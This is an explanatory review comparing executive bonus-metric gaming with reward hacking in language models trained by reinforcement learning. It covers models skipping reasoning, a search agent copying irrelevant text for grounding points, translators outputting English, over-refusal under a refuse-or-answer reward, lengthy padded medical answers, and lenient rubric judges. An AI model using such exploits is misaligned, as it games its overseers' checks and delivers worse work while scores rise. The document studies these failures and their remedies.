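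Second, a separate regression suggested the opposite. It tested whether results tend to fall in the same bin as a goal, and the relation was somewhat stronger for grants with several goals than for grants with one. The estimates were imprecise, and this method counts near misses as well as narrow passes.

Third, clustering can weaken even if gaming does not fall. Suppose a chief executive has goals for both earnings per share and operating income, and adds just enough accruals to reach the harder one. One result then lands just above its goal and the other well above. The executive has manipulated the accounts as much as under a single goal, but only half of the results cluster. Bennett and colleagues expect less clustering with several goals because it is difficult to narrowly beat them all at once. Their appendix includes an example of scattered results, from a company whose 2006 bonus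 plan gave a weight of 60% to earnings per share and 20% each to revenue and working capital. Earnings per share came in one cent above the level for the maximum payout and working capital comfortably beat its own maximum, but revenue fell 0.1% short of target.

Executives also have a reason to meet each target that has little to do with the payout, which is to avoid being dismissed. In the study's data, executives who missed a target were more than twice as likely as usual to be dismissed the following year, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. This estimate rests on only 31 dismissals. If it is right, lowering a measure's weight in the bonus would leave some of the incentive to manipulate that measure.

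### Financial and non-financial measures together

Other studies measure accruals directly to test whether non-financial measures, such as customer satisfaction or safety, reduce them. Ibrahim and Lloyd (2011) found lower discretionary accruals at US companies that used both financial and non-financial measures in their bonus contracts. *Getting Compensation Right* (2018) tested this on UK companies outside the financial sector, using 1,588 firm-years from 188 members of the FTSE 350 share index between 2005 and 2014.

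The UK study also looked for three kinds of real activities manipulation. A company can cut discretionary spending, such as research and advertising. It can produce more than it needs, which spreads fixed costs over more units and raises reported profit. It can also bring sales forward through discounts or easy credit, which leaves it with unusually little cash for its level of sales. The table shows how the use of non-financial measures was related to each sign of profit inflation.

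| Sign of profit inflation | Both kinds of measure, compared with financial only | Non-financial weight at least half, compared with all others |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | Lower by 0.4% of assets | Lower by 1.2% of assets |
| Cuts in discretionary spending | Less | Less (marginally significant) |
| Overproduction | No clear difference | Less (marginally significant) |
| Low cash flow from sales pushed forward | No clear difference | More |

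The bottom-right cell may show redirected gaming. Where non-financial measures carried at least half the weight, companies seem to have inflated profit less through accruals and more through discounts and easy credit. Only 7% of the sample, or roughly 110 firm-years, had such plans. A second test, which ignored whether the manipulation raised or lowered profit, also found fewer accruals at these companies. But in that test the increase was instead in unusual discretionary spending, and unusual cash flows were smaller.

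The size of the effect also varies widely between studies. Ibrahim and Lloyd found a US difference of 6.2% of assets, about 15 times the UK figure. For a company with $10 billion in assets, this would mean $620 million less in accruals. It is hard to believe that a modest change in the bonus formula could do so much. Non-financial measures carried an average weight of 15% in the UK sample, or about 24% among the companies that used them. The US is similar today. *What Companies Reward*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that financial measures still carry 70% to 75% of the weight in annual plans that use both kinds, so executives under these plans keep most of the reason to inflate profit.

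Companies that choose non-financial measures may have lower accruals for reasons other than the measures themselves. *Getting Compensation Right* cites a 1997 study by Ittner, Larcker and Rajan, which found that such companies were more often in regulated industries, had noisier financial results, and pursued strategies based on quality or innovation. A board that cares about quality may also hire a chief executive who wouldn't inflate profit under any formula. The UK study adjusts for regulation, board structure, company size and other measurable traits, but not for an executive's character. It applies a statistical method meant to deal with reverse causation to ownership and board structure, but not to the choice of bonus measures.

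The results on real manipulation may also reflect changes over time. The share of UK companies that used non-financial measures rose from 48% in 2005 to 74% in 2014, while official guidance encouraged boards to adopt them. The study measures discretionary accruals against the same industry in the same year, so a general fall in accruals would not distort those results, but it describes no such yearly comparison for real manipulation. If companies became less willing to cut research or advertising for other reasons, such as stricter governance, the results could reflect that change rather than an effect of the bonus formula.

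### Paying for each target or requiring all conditions

The studies so far treat all plans with several measures alike, although the rule for combining the measures may matter more than their number. Francesca Franco and Oktay Urcan compared two such rules in share grants, which executives receive only if the company meets certain targets. A summative grant adds together separate payments for each target. A binding grant pays nothing, however high the company's profit, unless the company meets certain conditions, sometimes called circuit-breakers. In the terms used earlier, summative grants use additive aggregation and binding grants use joint aggregation. Some AI developers also use joint aggregation in rewards for models.

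Suppose a grant pays an executive $1 million for meeting an earnings-per-share target and $1 million for meeting a customer satisfaction target. In November, the executive expects the company to miss the earnings target slightly unless it inflates its profit, and to have a 60% chance of meeting the satisfaction target. Under a summative grant, inflating profit earns the executive $1 million whether or not the company meets the satisfaction target. If satisfaction is a binding condition, inflating profit earns that $1 million only if the company also meets the satisfaction target, so its expected value falls to $600,000. An executive who considers the risk of being caught as bad as losing $800,000 would inflate profit under the summative grant but not under the binding one.

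The binding condition has two weaknesses. Once the executive knows that customers are satisfied, inflating profit is again worth the full $1 million. And if the executive is sure of reaching the earnings target, satisfaction decides the whole $2 million instead of half, which doubles the incentive to manipulate the satisfaction survey.

In *Making Sense of Multi-Metric Vesting Schemes for Executive Compensation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Franco and Urcan study grants to 6,947 executives at 841 companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, between 2006 and 2019. They chose grants with exactly one earnings measure, most often earnings per share or operating income, to see how executives treat earnings when a grant also has other targets. About 28% of the grants depended on earnings alone, 54% added other targets summatively, and 18% made other targets binding.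 The other targets included share returns, revenue, cash flow, return on capital and non-financial measures.

The study first compares reported earnings with their targets. Earnings cluster strongly just above the target under summative grants and much less under binding ones, Costa reports in *It's Easy to Talk About Bonuses*, an article for Bocconi University, where Franco works. The comparison tracks only the earnings target, so a second measure that lands far above its own goal can't dilute the clustering, which is one of the problems in the research by Bennett and colleagues.

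The study also found that earnings varied less from year to year under binding grants, mainly because the discretionary part varied less. This suggests less manipulation in either direction, provided that the researchers can separate discretionary earnings correctly from the rest of profit. Smoothing profit, which is a form of gaming, makes the discretionary part more variable because it has to offset changes in the business. If underlying profit is $80 million one year and $120 million the next, a manager who reports $100 million in both has to add $20 million and then subtract $20 million. Franco and Urcan also found that binding grants gave executives weaker incentives to misreport.

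Franco and Urcan, in *Multi-metric vesting schemes in executive performance equity grants*, conclude that binding grants limit executives' fixation on earnings compared with both summative grants and grants that depend on earnings alone. Earnings cluster strongly under summative share grants even though these also have several targets, which suggests that merely adding a target is not enough. This is hard to reconcile with Gopalan's general advice to use several measures. However, the two studies cover different kinds of pay, since most of the grants that Bennett and colleagues examined paid cash.

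To identify the effect, the study compares the different types of grant, with earnings-only grants as the baseline. It repeats the analysis with corporate executives only, because the head of a division may have a target for that division's profit instead of the whole company's. This check addresses mismatched targets but not the way boards choose their grants. A board that insists on binding conditions may also question optimistic estimates more closely or dismiss executives who mislead it. In describing the study, Franco and Urcan mention no rule change or other outside event that led some boards to adopt binding conditions while similar boards did not. Such an event would make it easier to separate the effect of the formula from that of a strict board.

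Executives may also manipulate the binding measures themselves. Return on capital is profit divided by the capital a company uses, so the same accruals that lift earnings over their target can satisfy a return-on-capital condition. Executives can also time disclosures to influence a share-price condition. Less earnings manipulation is therefore good evidence of less gaming only if executives did not manipulate the binding measures instead.

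### The costs of more measures

Companies can also add measures to reduce the risk that a plan pays nothing. Guerdon Associates, a pay consultancy, suggests this in *Executive long term incentive vesting more often but of less value*, preferably with measures that don't move together. Suppose each measure independently has a 60% chance of reaching its target, and pays in full or not at all. A plan with one measure pays nothing in 40% of years, but a summative plan with three equally weighted measures pays nothing in only about 6%. The average payout is 60% of the maximum under both plans.

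*Short-Term Incentive Metrics* (Harrington and Reilly, 2026), written for the advisory firm ISS-Corporate, examined annual bonus plans at S&P 1500 companies from 2018 to 2025. Plans with more measures typically paid more, especially from four measures upward, but the companies that used them did not have consistently higher shareholder returns. Among plans with six or more measures, relative returns tended to decline. Payouts were much less closely related to the number of measures at the largest companies, which face the most outside scrutiny.

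One possible explanation is that boards add measures on which the company is likely to do well. Kim and Yang found that companies tend to choose measures on which they have already outperformed their industry peers, and measures that fluctuate less. But Harrington and Reilly compared median payouts, which can change when a plan spreads its risk even if the average stays the same. They do not claim that the extra measures caused the higher payouts or the lower returns.

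*Complexity of CEO Compensation Packages* (Albuquerque, Carter and Lynch, 2018) studies complexity more broadly, using an index that rises with the number of pay components, performance measures and measurement periods, and with the use of peer comparisons. The index rose steadily from 2006 to 2016 in a sample of 991 US companies. Some of the complexity reflected the business, since larger companies and those that did more research had more complex contracts. Contracts were also more complex at companies that hired more pay consultants or whose peers had complex contracts.

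The researchers then looked at the complexity that a company's economic characteristics did not explain. Companies with more of it paid their chief executives more than the job would predict, but also had lower discretionary accruals. The researchers suggest that an executive with many goals gains less by manipulating any one of them. The higher pay could mean that complexity helps executives hide excessive pay, or that boards have to compensate them for taking more risk.

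In 2018 the researchers found only limited evidence that companies with more complex pay contracts later performed worse. In the 2023 version, by Albuquerque, Carter and colleagues, this relation was among the main findings, and they linked it to the influence of outside pressures on the contracts. The relation was weaker where a contract's measures were more closely correlated, which they read as a sign that executives make worse decisions when they have to keep track of too many unrelated goals. If so, boards face a trade-off, because measures with unrelated errors are harder to game together but may also be harder for executives to use as a guide.

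Companies in trouble may also rewrite their pay plans, which would link complexity to poor results even if complexity did no harm. The 2018 version found that complexity tends to rise after poor performance and when a company hires a new chief executive. *Do Informative Stock Prices Simplify Executive Compensation?* (Bennett, Garvey and colleagues, 2019) partly addresses this by studying periods when investors withdrew money from mutual funds. The funds then had to sell shares, which made share prices less informative for reasons outside the companies' control. Chief executives' pay became more complex in these periods. The study also links complexity to excess pay, more perks and lower return on assets. But a less informative share price could harm a company in other ways, so the withdrawals are better evidence of why pay becomes complex than of the effects of complexity.

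### Sustainability targets

Companies made more use of non-financial measures after the pandemic, including sustainability targets such as lower emissions or fewer workplace accidents. Harrington and Reilly note that companies usually assess these measures from internal data or a board committee's judgment, and often disclose only a general description of the goal. When an executive meets such a target, outsiders can rarely tell whether the company did well, the target was easy, or the committee was generous. The same doubt applies to Grasso's high scores on his qualitative targets.

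*Beyond ESG*, by Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober, finds that the choice of measures does not seem to have a large effect on how much executives are paid, or on how closely their pay follows the share price, earnings or environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The researchers think companies use the measures mainly to build agreement among shareholders about pay. Easy targets could explain the finding, because an executive who always meets a target receives the same amount whether sustainability improves a little or a lot. But small weights on the measures could also explain it, so the finding does not show that the targets are easy.

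An easy target can still reduce the manipulation of profit. If a board moves 10% of the bonus from earnings to an emissions target that nobody ever misses, that 10% becomes in effect a fixed salary. The executive then has slightly less reason to raise earnings, whether by inflating them or by earning them honestly, and no new reason to cut emissions. A study of accruals would show an improvement. Some of the lower accruals under mixed plans could therefore come from weaker profit incentives, with no contribution from the non-financial measures themselves.

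### Gaming outside the formula

To learn whether extra measures reduce the total loss from gaming, researchers would have to track all the main forms of gaming at once. Bennett and colleagues examined accruals, spending cuts and buybacks, but only in companies close to a goal. The UK study covers accruals and three kinds of real manipulation. Franco and Urcan focus mainly on reported earnings, and Albuquerque and colleagues on accruals. None of these studies tracks the timing of disclosures or executives' trades in their own companies' shares.

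*Get the Money Somehow* (Gao, 2026) compares chief executives who narrowly missed a goal for performance relative to other companies with those who narrowly beat one. Executives can't easily steer their results to just above such a goal, so the two groups should be similar apart from the pay one of them lost. Those who narrowly missed later earned higher abnormal profits from trading their own company's shares and became less likely to publish forecasts of earnings and sales. Gao concludes that executives can use insider trading to make up for lost pay, which weakens the incentive the goal was meant to provide.

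Bennett and colleagues found no clustering at relative goals, and Gopalan recommends them for that reason. A board that followed this advice might stop executives from manipulating reported results, but some executives who missed the goal would recover part of their pay by trading at other investors' expense. Gao does not measure whether those investors' loss is larger or smaller than the loss that relative goals prevent.

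Later company performance could in principle capture the harm from every kind of gaming, including kinds that researchers do not observe. Albuquerque and colleagues link complex contracts to lower accruals, but also to weaker performance in later years. However, performance would also suffer if honest executives found the contract hard to follow. The lower accruals are reasonable evidence that some boards reduced one kind of gaming, but the effect on the total loss to shareholders remains unknown.

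## What do trained models do with a weighted sum of rewards?

AI researchers can train the same model twice from the same starting point, changing one term of the reward, and read all the resulting answers. Researchers who study executives can't rerun a company's year under a different bonus plan, so it is much easier for AI researchers to learn whether an added measure reduces gaming, as long as they look beyond the behavior the measure was meant to stop.

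### Penalties for two known tricks

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions from US medical exams. The models had to put their reasoning in one marked block and their final answer in another. An earlier project had found that models trained this way would state the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, or write their reasoning outside the block. The new reward penalized both habits:

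$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{correct}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A program checks for premature answers by comparing the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, $P_{\text{answer}}$ equals that similarity. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

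The table compares training without the penalties and with them. The hacking rate is the share of answers that showed either habit.

| Model and test questions | Hacking rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same kind of exam | 23% → 5% | 34% → 40% |
| Qwen, broader health questions | 45% → 20% | 19% → 19% |
| Llama, same kind of exam | 11% → 6% | 41% → 42% |
| Llama, broader health questions | 32% → 36% | 20% → 15% |

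The penalties reduced both habits in three of the four comparisons, with no visible loss of accuracy. Llama got slightly worse on unfamiliar questions. Each test had only 200 questions, so the small differences mean little, but Qwen's improvement is large.

The weakness is that the hacking rate comes from the same two detectors as the penalties. A model that reworded the giveaway phrase, or padded the block with empty reasoning, would escape both the penalty and the count. Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare answers, who preferred the trained Llama model's to the original's, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Two AI judges rated the answers for gaming too, but their ratings were essentially uncorrelated. The study leaves other forms of gaming to future work, so it shows that penalties can suppress habits the designer already knows about, but not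 whether new ones replaced them. Penalizing suspicious reasoning can also teach a model to hide it.

### A search agent that scored well and answered badly

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a composite reward that failed in a more informative way. Verma trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool, using this reward:

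$$R = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. The grounding term rewards answers whose words appear in the passages the agent retrieved. The three penalties cover the number of searches, near-duplicate searches and malformed calls to the search tool. Verma chose each term to counter a known failure. Grounding, for example, discourages an agent from guessing from memory.

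At training step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right, on average across several test sets. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The agent also did very well on the added reward terms at that point, with grounding at about 88% and only about one search per question. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, cut-off answers. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

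Verma blames the form of the reward, which gives points for good habits whether or not the answer is right. If full grounding is worth 0.4 points, an agent that copies an irrelevant phrase from its first search result gets 0.4 for a wrong answer. An agent that searches several times and gives a half-right answer in its own words gets 0.5 for F1 and loses perhaps 0.15 for the searches, for a total of 0.35, so copying is easier and scores higher. Stopping after one search probably also hurt accuracy, since some of the questions required two or three.

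The extra terms did help. Verma also trained an agent on F1 alone, which searched repeatedly without becoming more accurate. That run collapsed too, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. The composite reward stopped the repeated searching, but the agent then lost accuracy in a different way. In a later comparison, an agent trained on the plain sum lasted longer than the one trained on F1. Verma's explanation is that the model learns nothing from a single measure once all the answers in a group get the same score, and that this rarely happens on several unrelated measures at once.

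Verma's repair paid the other terms only to the extent that the answer was correct:

$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\cdot(\text{the other four terms})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 when F1 is 0 to 0.73 when F1 is 1. The multiplier on the other terms is therefore 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. In the example, copying now scores 0 and the half-right answer scores 0.5 − 0.31 × 0.15, or about 0.45. The multiplier rises smoothly so that a nearly correct answer still gets a little reward for good habits.

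This multiplier also cancels the penalties when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent searched once or ten times, so the agent has no reason to limit its searches on questions it expects to fail. Verma notes that if nearly every answer is wrong, the other terms almost never count, so the model can't learn from them.

According to Verma, the repair ended the hacking. But the evidence comes from one practitioner's runs on one or a few graphics processors, and the measurements are imprecise. Verma first compared versions of the agent on about 36 questions per test set, where a score near 50% is uncertain by about 16 points either way. Two later evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per set, put its average at 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The later comparison also suggests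 that something besides the repair helped prevent a collapse, because the agent trained on the plain sum did not collapse there and only performed worse. Verma planned to remove the added terms one at a time, but ran out of memory in the run without grounding, paused the one without the cost penalty, and never started the one without the redundancy penalty. It is therefore unclear which term caused the harm.

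### Why stated weights can mislead

Verma argues that raising the weight on correctness to fix such a reward only moves the exploit. Another reason to doubt this fix is that GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so a measure matters only to the extent that its scores differ between those answers. If every answer earns the full format score, that score adds the same constant to each total and cancels out in the comparison.

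Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the consequence. They show how strongly each measure correlates with the advantage, the number that decides which answers training makes more likely. If the measures are uncorrelated with one another, and with weights included, the result is:

$$\text{corr}(m_k, A) = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2\sigma_n^2}}$$

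where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of measure $k$, a measure of how widely its scores spread. What counts is the weight multiplied by the spread.

Suppose a translation reward weights accuracy at 70% and readability at 30%. Across different translations of a sentence, accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.035 for accuracy and 0.075 for readability, so the advantage has a correlation of only 0.42 with accuracy and 0.91 with readability. The designer has in effect made readability the main goal. To give the two equal influence, the designer would have to weight accuracy five times as heavily as readability.

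Ichihara and colleagues observed this when they trained models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese. Their reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. A Llama model trained for Japanese raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it returned simple English instead of a translation, and the readability formula rated this as very easy Japanese. In the Chinese version, training raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%.

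They tried two remedies. One was to rescale each measure to the same spread within each group before adding them, which is also the core of the method by Liu and colleagues. This cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. The other was a large penalty for any output not in Chinese, which cut the share to 1.2% without rescaling. As a held-out measure, a separate AI judge compared the trained model's translations with the original model's. It chose the trained model's in 33.2% of cases under the plain sum, 71.7% with rescaling and 71.5% with the penalty. Because overall quality recovered along with the targeted behavior, this is good evidence that an added term can reduce gaming and not merely redirect it. However, a program can detect the wrong language more reliably than it can detect most other failures.

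The drawback of rescaling is that it gives every measure the same influence, including one that is mostly noise. If all the translations in a group are almost equally readable, rescaling magnifies trivial differences in readability. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal influence is a poor choice when some measures are less reliable or less important than others.

A measure can also dominate because it is easy to satisfy. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). In one run, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. They then lowered the weight on length for a model with 7 billion parameters. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Overlong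 answers became clearly more common only at 0.25, so a designer could not have used the weight to trade length smoothly against accuracy.

Awarding the length point only for correct answers worked better. The original model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems but exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its answers. The table shows the results after training.

| Length point | Method | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
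|---|---|---|---|
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | Liu and colleagues' rescaling | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct answers only | Liu and colleagues' rescaling | 57.7% | 12.3% |

After training with rescaling and the conditional point, the model was more accurate and its responses were much shorter than before. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 4.6 percentage points is between one and two problems, although the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each.

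Verma tried a similar approach four times, rescaling the search agent's terms separately, and every attempt did worse than the repaired sum. Verma attributes this to accuracy, grounding and the number of searches moving together in that task, so that separate adjustments pulled the model in conflicting directions.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of the measures so far have been fixed programs, but a rubric score depends on a judge. It can mislead either because the judge is wrong or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems.

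One study trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. In each field, two runs differed only in the judge, with one using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades never affected training. On answers from the model before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

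The main statistic is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the model gained ten points and the panel unanimously rejected criteria worth four of them, the rate would be 40%.

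| Field | Weak judge, first check → end | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the credit the model was learning to earn was for things it had not done. The rate of such unearned credit was much lower under the strong judge and did not rise. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again rose by about 25 points, so using more capable models did not prevent the problem.

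A high exploitation rate doesn't mean the answers became worse than before training. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The original model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score rose to 0.293 at step 200 and slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450. By the baseline of Laidlaw and colleagues, the weak-judge run would not count as reward hacking on this test, because it ended above its starting point. A stricter comparison is with the strong-judge run, which ended about 0.04 higher.

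The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, and accepted answers on the right topic without checking the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon (2026) tested for such mistakes more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and used another model to delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a heart patient lived. Instead of a question, the answer had only a remark that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gave credit. In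 their training runs on HealthBench, the reward rose while scores from a panel of stronger judges fell. This is worse than in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the panel's scores improved at first and then leveled off.

The panel also makes mistakes. On medical answers that human experts had graded, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. So when the panel and the strong judge disagree, the panel could be wrong, and some of the 15–21% may not be exploitation. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes this less likely, but it doesn't help with mistakes they share.

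Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign in the trained model. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric's requirements. It closely tracked the panel's scores, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. The training reward, however, kept rising until the end or close to it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

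### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a perfect judge can only check what the rubric contains. To find out what the rubrics missed, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after the medical training run that used the strong judge. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the same three judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

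| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only about 9% went to things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. Safety disclaimers showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

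In an additive rubric like this, a longer answer has more chances to earn points and risks losing few. Suppose a model adds ten medical claims to an answer. Three match criteria worth two points each, and two are false. If the rubric has a single one-point criterion against false statements, the model gains six points and loses at most one, even though a doctor might consider the answer dangerous.

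A stronger judge helped here too, removing more than half of the loss in both medicine and science. According to GPT-5.4, one member of the panel, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. The remaining loss came at least partly from the rubrics, which lacked criteria that the strong judge could not supply.

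The size of the remaining loss depends on how the panel judged without a rubric. Its instructions asked it to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, two areas where long answers do worse. Patients might value completeness more. The trained model's HealthBench score rose, but about three quarters of the weight in that benchmark's rubrics also rewards including things. When the panel rated answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, the overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. A held-out test can miss the same problems as the training formula even if its questions and authors are different.

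Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They also report the link between the rubrics' contents and the longer answers as a correlation. Training on the same rubrics with more weight on errors would test that link directly.

### Do richer rewards always help?

If a reward omits something important, the obvious remedy is to add a term for it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models that answer questions about images. The models were meant to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They built three increasingly detailed rewards and trained models of four sizes on each.

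The simplest reward scored the decision to answer or refuse, along with minor adjustments for length and repetition. On a risky question, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a harmless one, answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5. If a model puts the probability of risk at $p$, refusing is the better choice when:

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p)$$

This holds whenever $p$ is above one third, so a model trained on this reward should refuse many questions that are probably harmless. Over-refusal was indeed the main form of gaming.

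The next reward added a term $k$ for using the same words as a reference answer. The most detailed one also added two terms for visual evidence:

$$R = 0.5\,b + k + 0.5\,e - 0.8\,h + \text{minor adjustments}$$

Here $b$ scores the decision, with somewhat different point values than before. $e$ rewards naming objects from a list of what the image shows, and $h$ penalizes words found in neither that list nor the reference answer. A larger model that took no part in this training then judged which answers gamed the reward.

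| Model size (billions of parameters) | Decision only | Plus reference answer | Plus visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Comparing answers with a reference reduced gaming at every size. The points for refusing changed at the same time, but this only moved the break-even probability from 33% to 36%, so the comparison probably caused most of the reduction. Adding a term for visual evidence then made gaming slightly more common. The term matched keywords, so a model could earn points by mentioning objects without using them in its answer. The formula also gave the most points for the first few matches. The lists averaged 19 items, and naming five earned about half of the available evidence points.

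The increase was only 2 to 3 percentage points, or 7 to 11 answers out of 320. An increase that small could easily be chance in one model, but it is less likely to be chance in all four model sizes. Larger models gamed every version of the reward less, but size did not make up for a poor reward. Under the decision-only reward, the largest model gave worse answers than before this training on 54.9% of questions, compared with 26.4% with the reference answer included.

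In a separate experiment with questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with an AI judge that checked whether the image supported the answer. Gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence terms help only if the check is reliable. This is plausible and fits the findings on weak and strong rubric judges, but the two experiments differed in task as well as check. Running both checks on the same questions would isolate the effect of the check.

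### Using several reward models at once

Designers can also add scorers that all measure the same thing. Before rubrics became common, developers often trained a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Some combined several reward models into an ensemble by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often made the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately.

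Later work on image generation reached a similar conclusion. According to Yao and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that models could exploit both rewards for attractive images and rewards for matching the request, and that combining them only partly solved the problem. This agrees with the theory that averaging removes separate errors but leaves shared ones. The rubric judges studied by Mahmoud and colleagues may also share errors, since the weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though not necessarily on the same answers.

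## Does it matter how the measures are combined?

Several of the repairs in the last section, such as Verma's correctness gate, kept the same measures and changed only how they were combined. To see how much this can matter, suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a baby's fever. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on three equally weighted measures: advice on when to seek urgent care, an explanation of possible causes, and tips for home care. Answer A scores 0.7 on all three. Answer B is longer and scores 1.0 on causes and home care, but only 0.2 on urgent care.

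| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | B's gain from 0.1 more on urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All-must-hold groups | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Constraint on urgent care | 0.70 | Ruled out | 0 |

In the row for groups, urgent care and causes form one group worth two thirds of the score, and home care forms another worth one third. A group earns its weight only if every measure in it reaches 0.5. The constraint requires at least 0.5 on urgent care and then ranks answers by their average on the other two measures.

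Only the weighted sum ranks Answer B first. Under the product or the minimum, slightly better advice on urgent care raises B's score three times as much as under the sum. Under the groups and the constraint, that improvement adds nothing until the urgent-care score reaches 0.5. The product and the minimum also differ, because the minimum depends only on the weakest measure.

### One checklist, summed or grouped

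*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the rule for combining measures while keeping the measures the same. The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GRPO and rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. The standard reward was the weighted sum of the criteria that a judge model marked as met.

They then scored the models on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that were not used in training. These check, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

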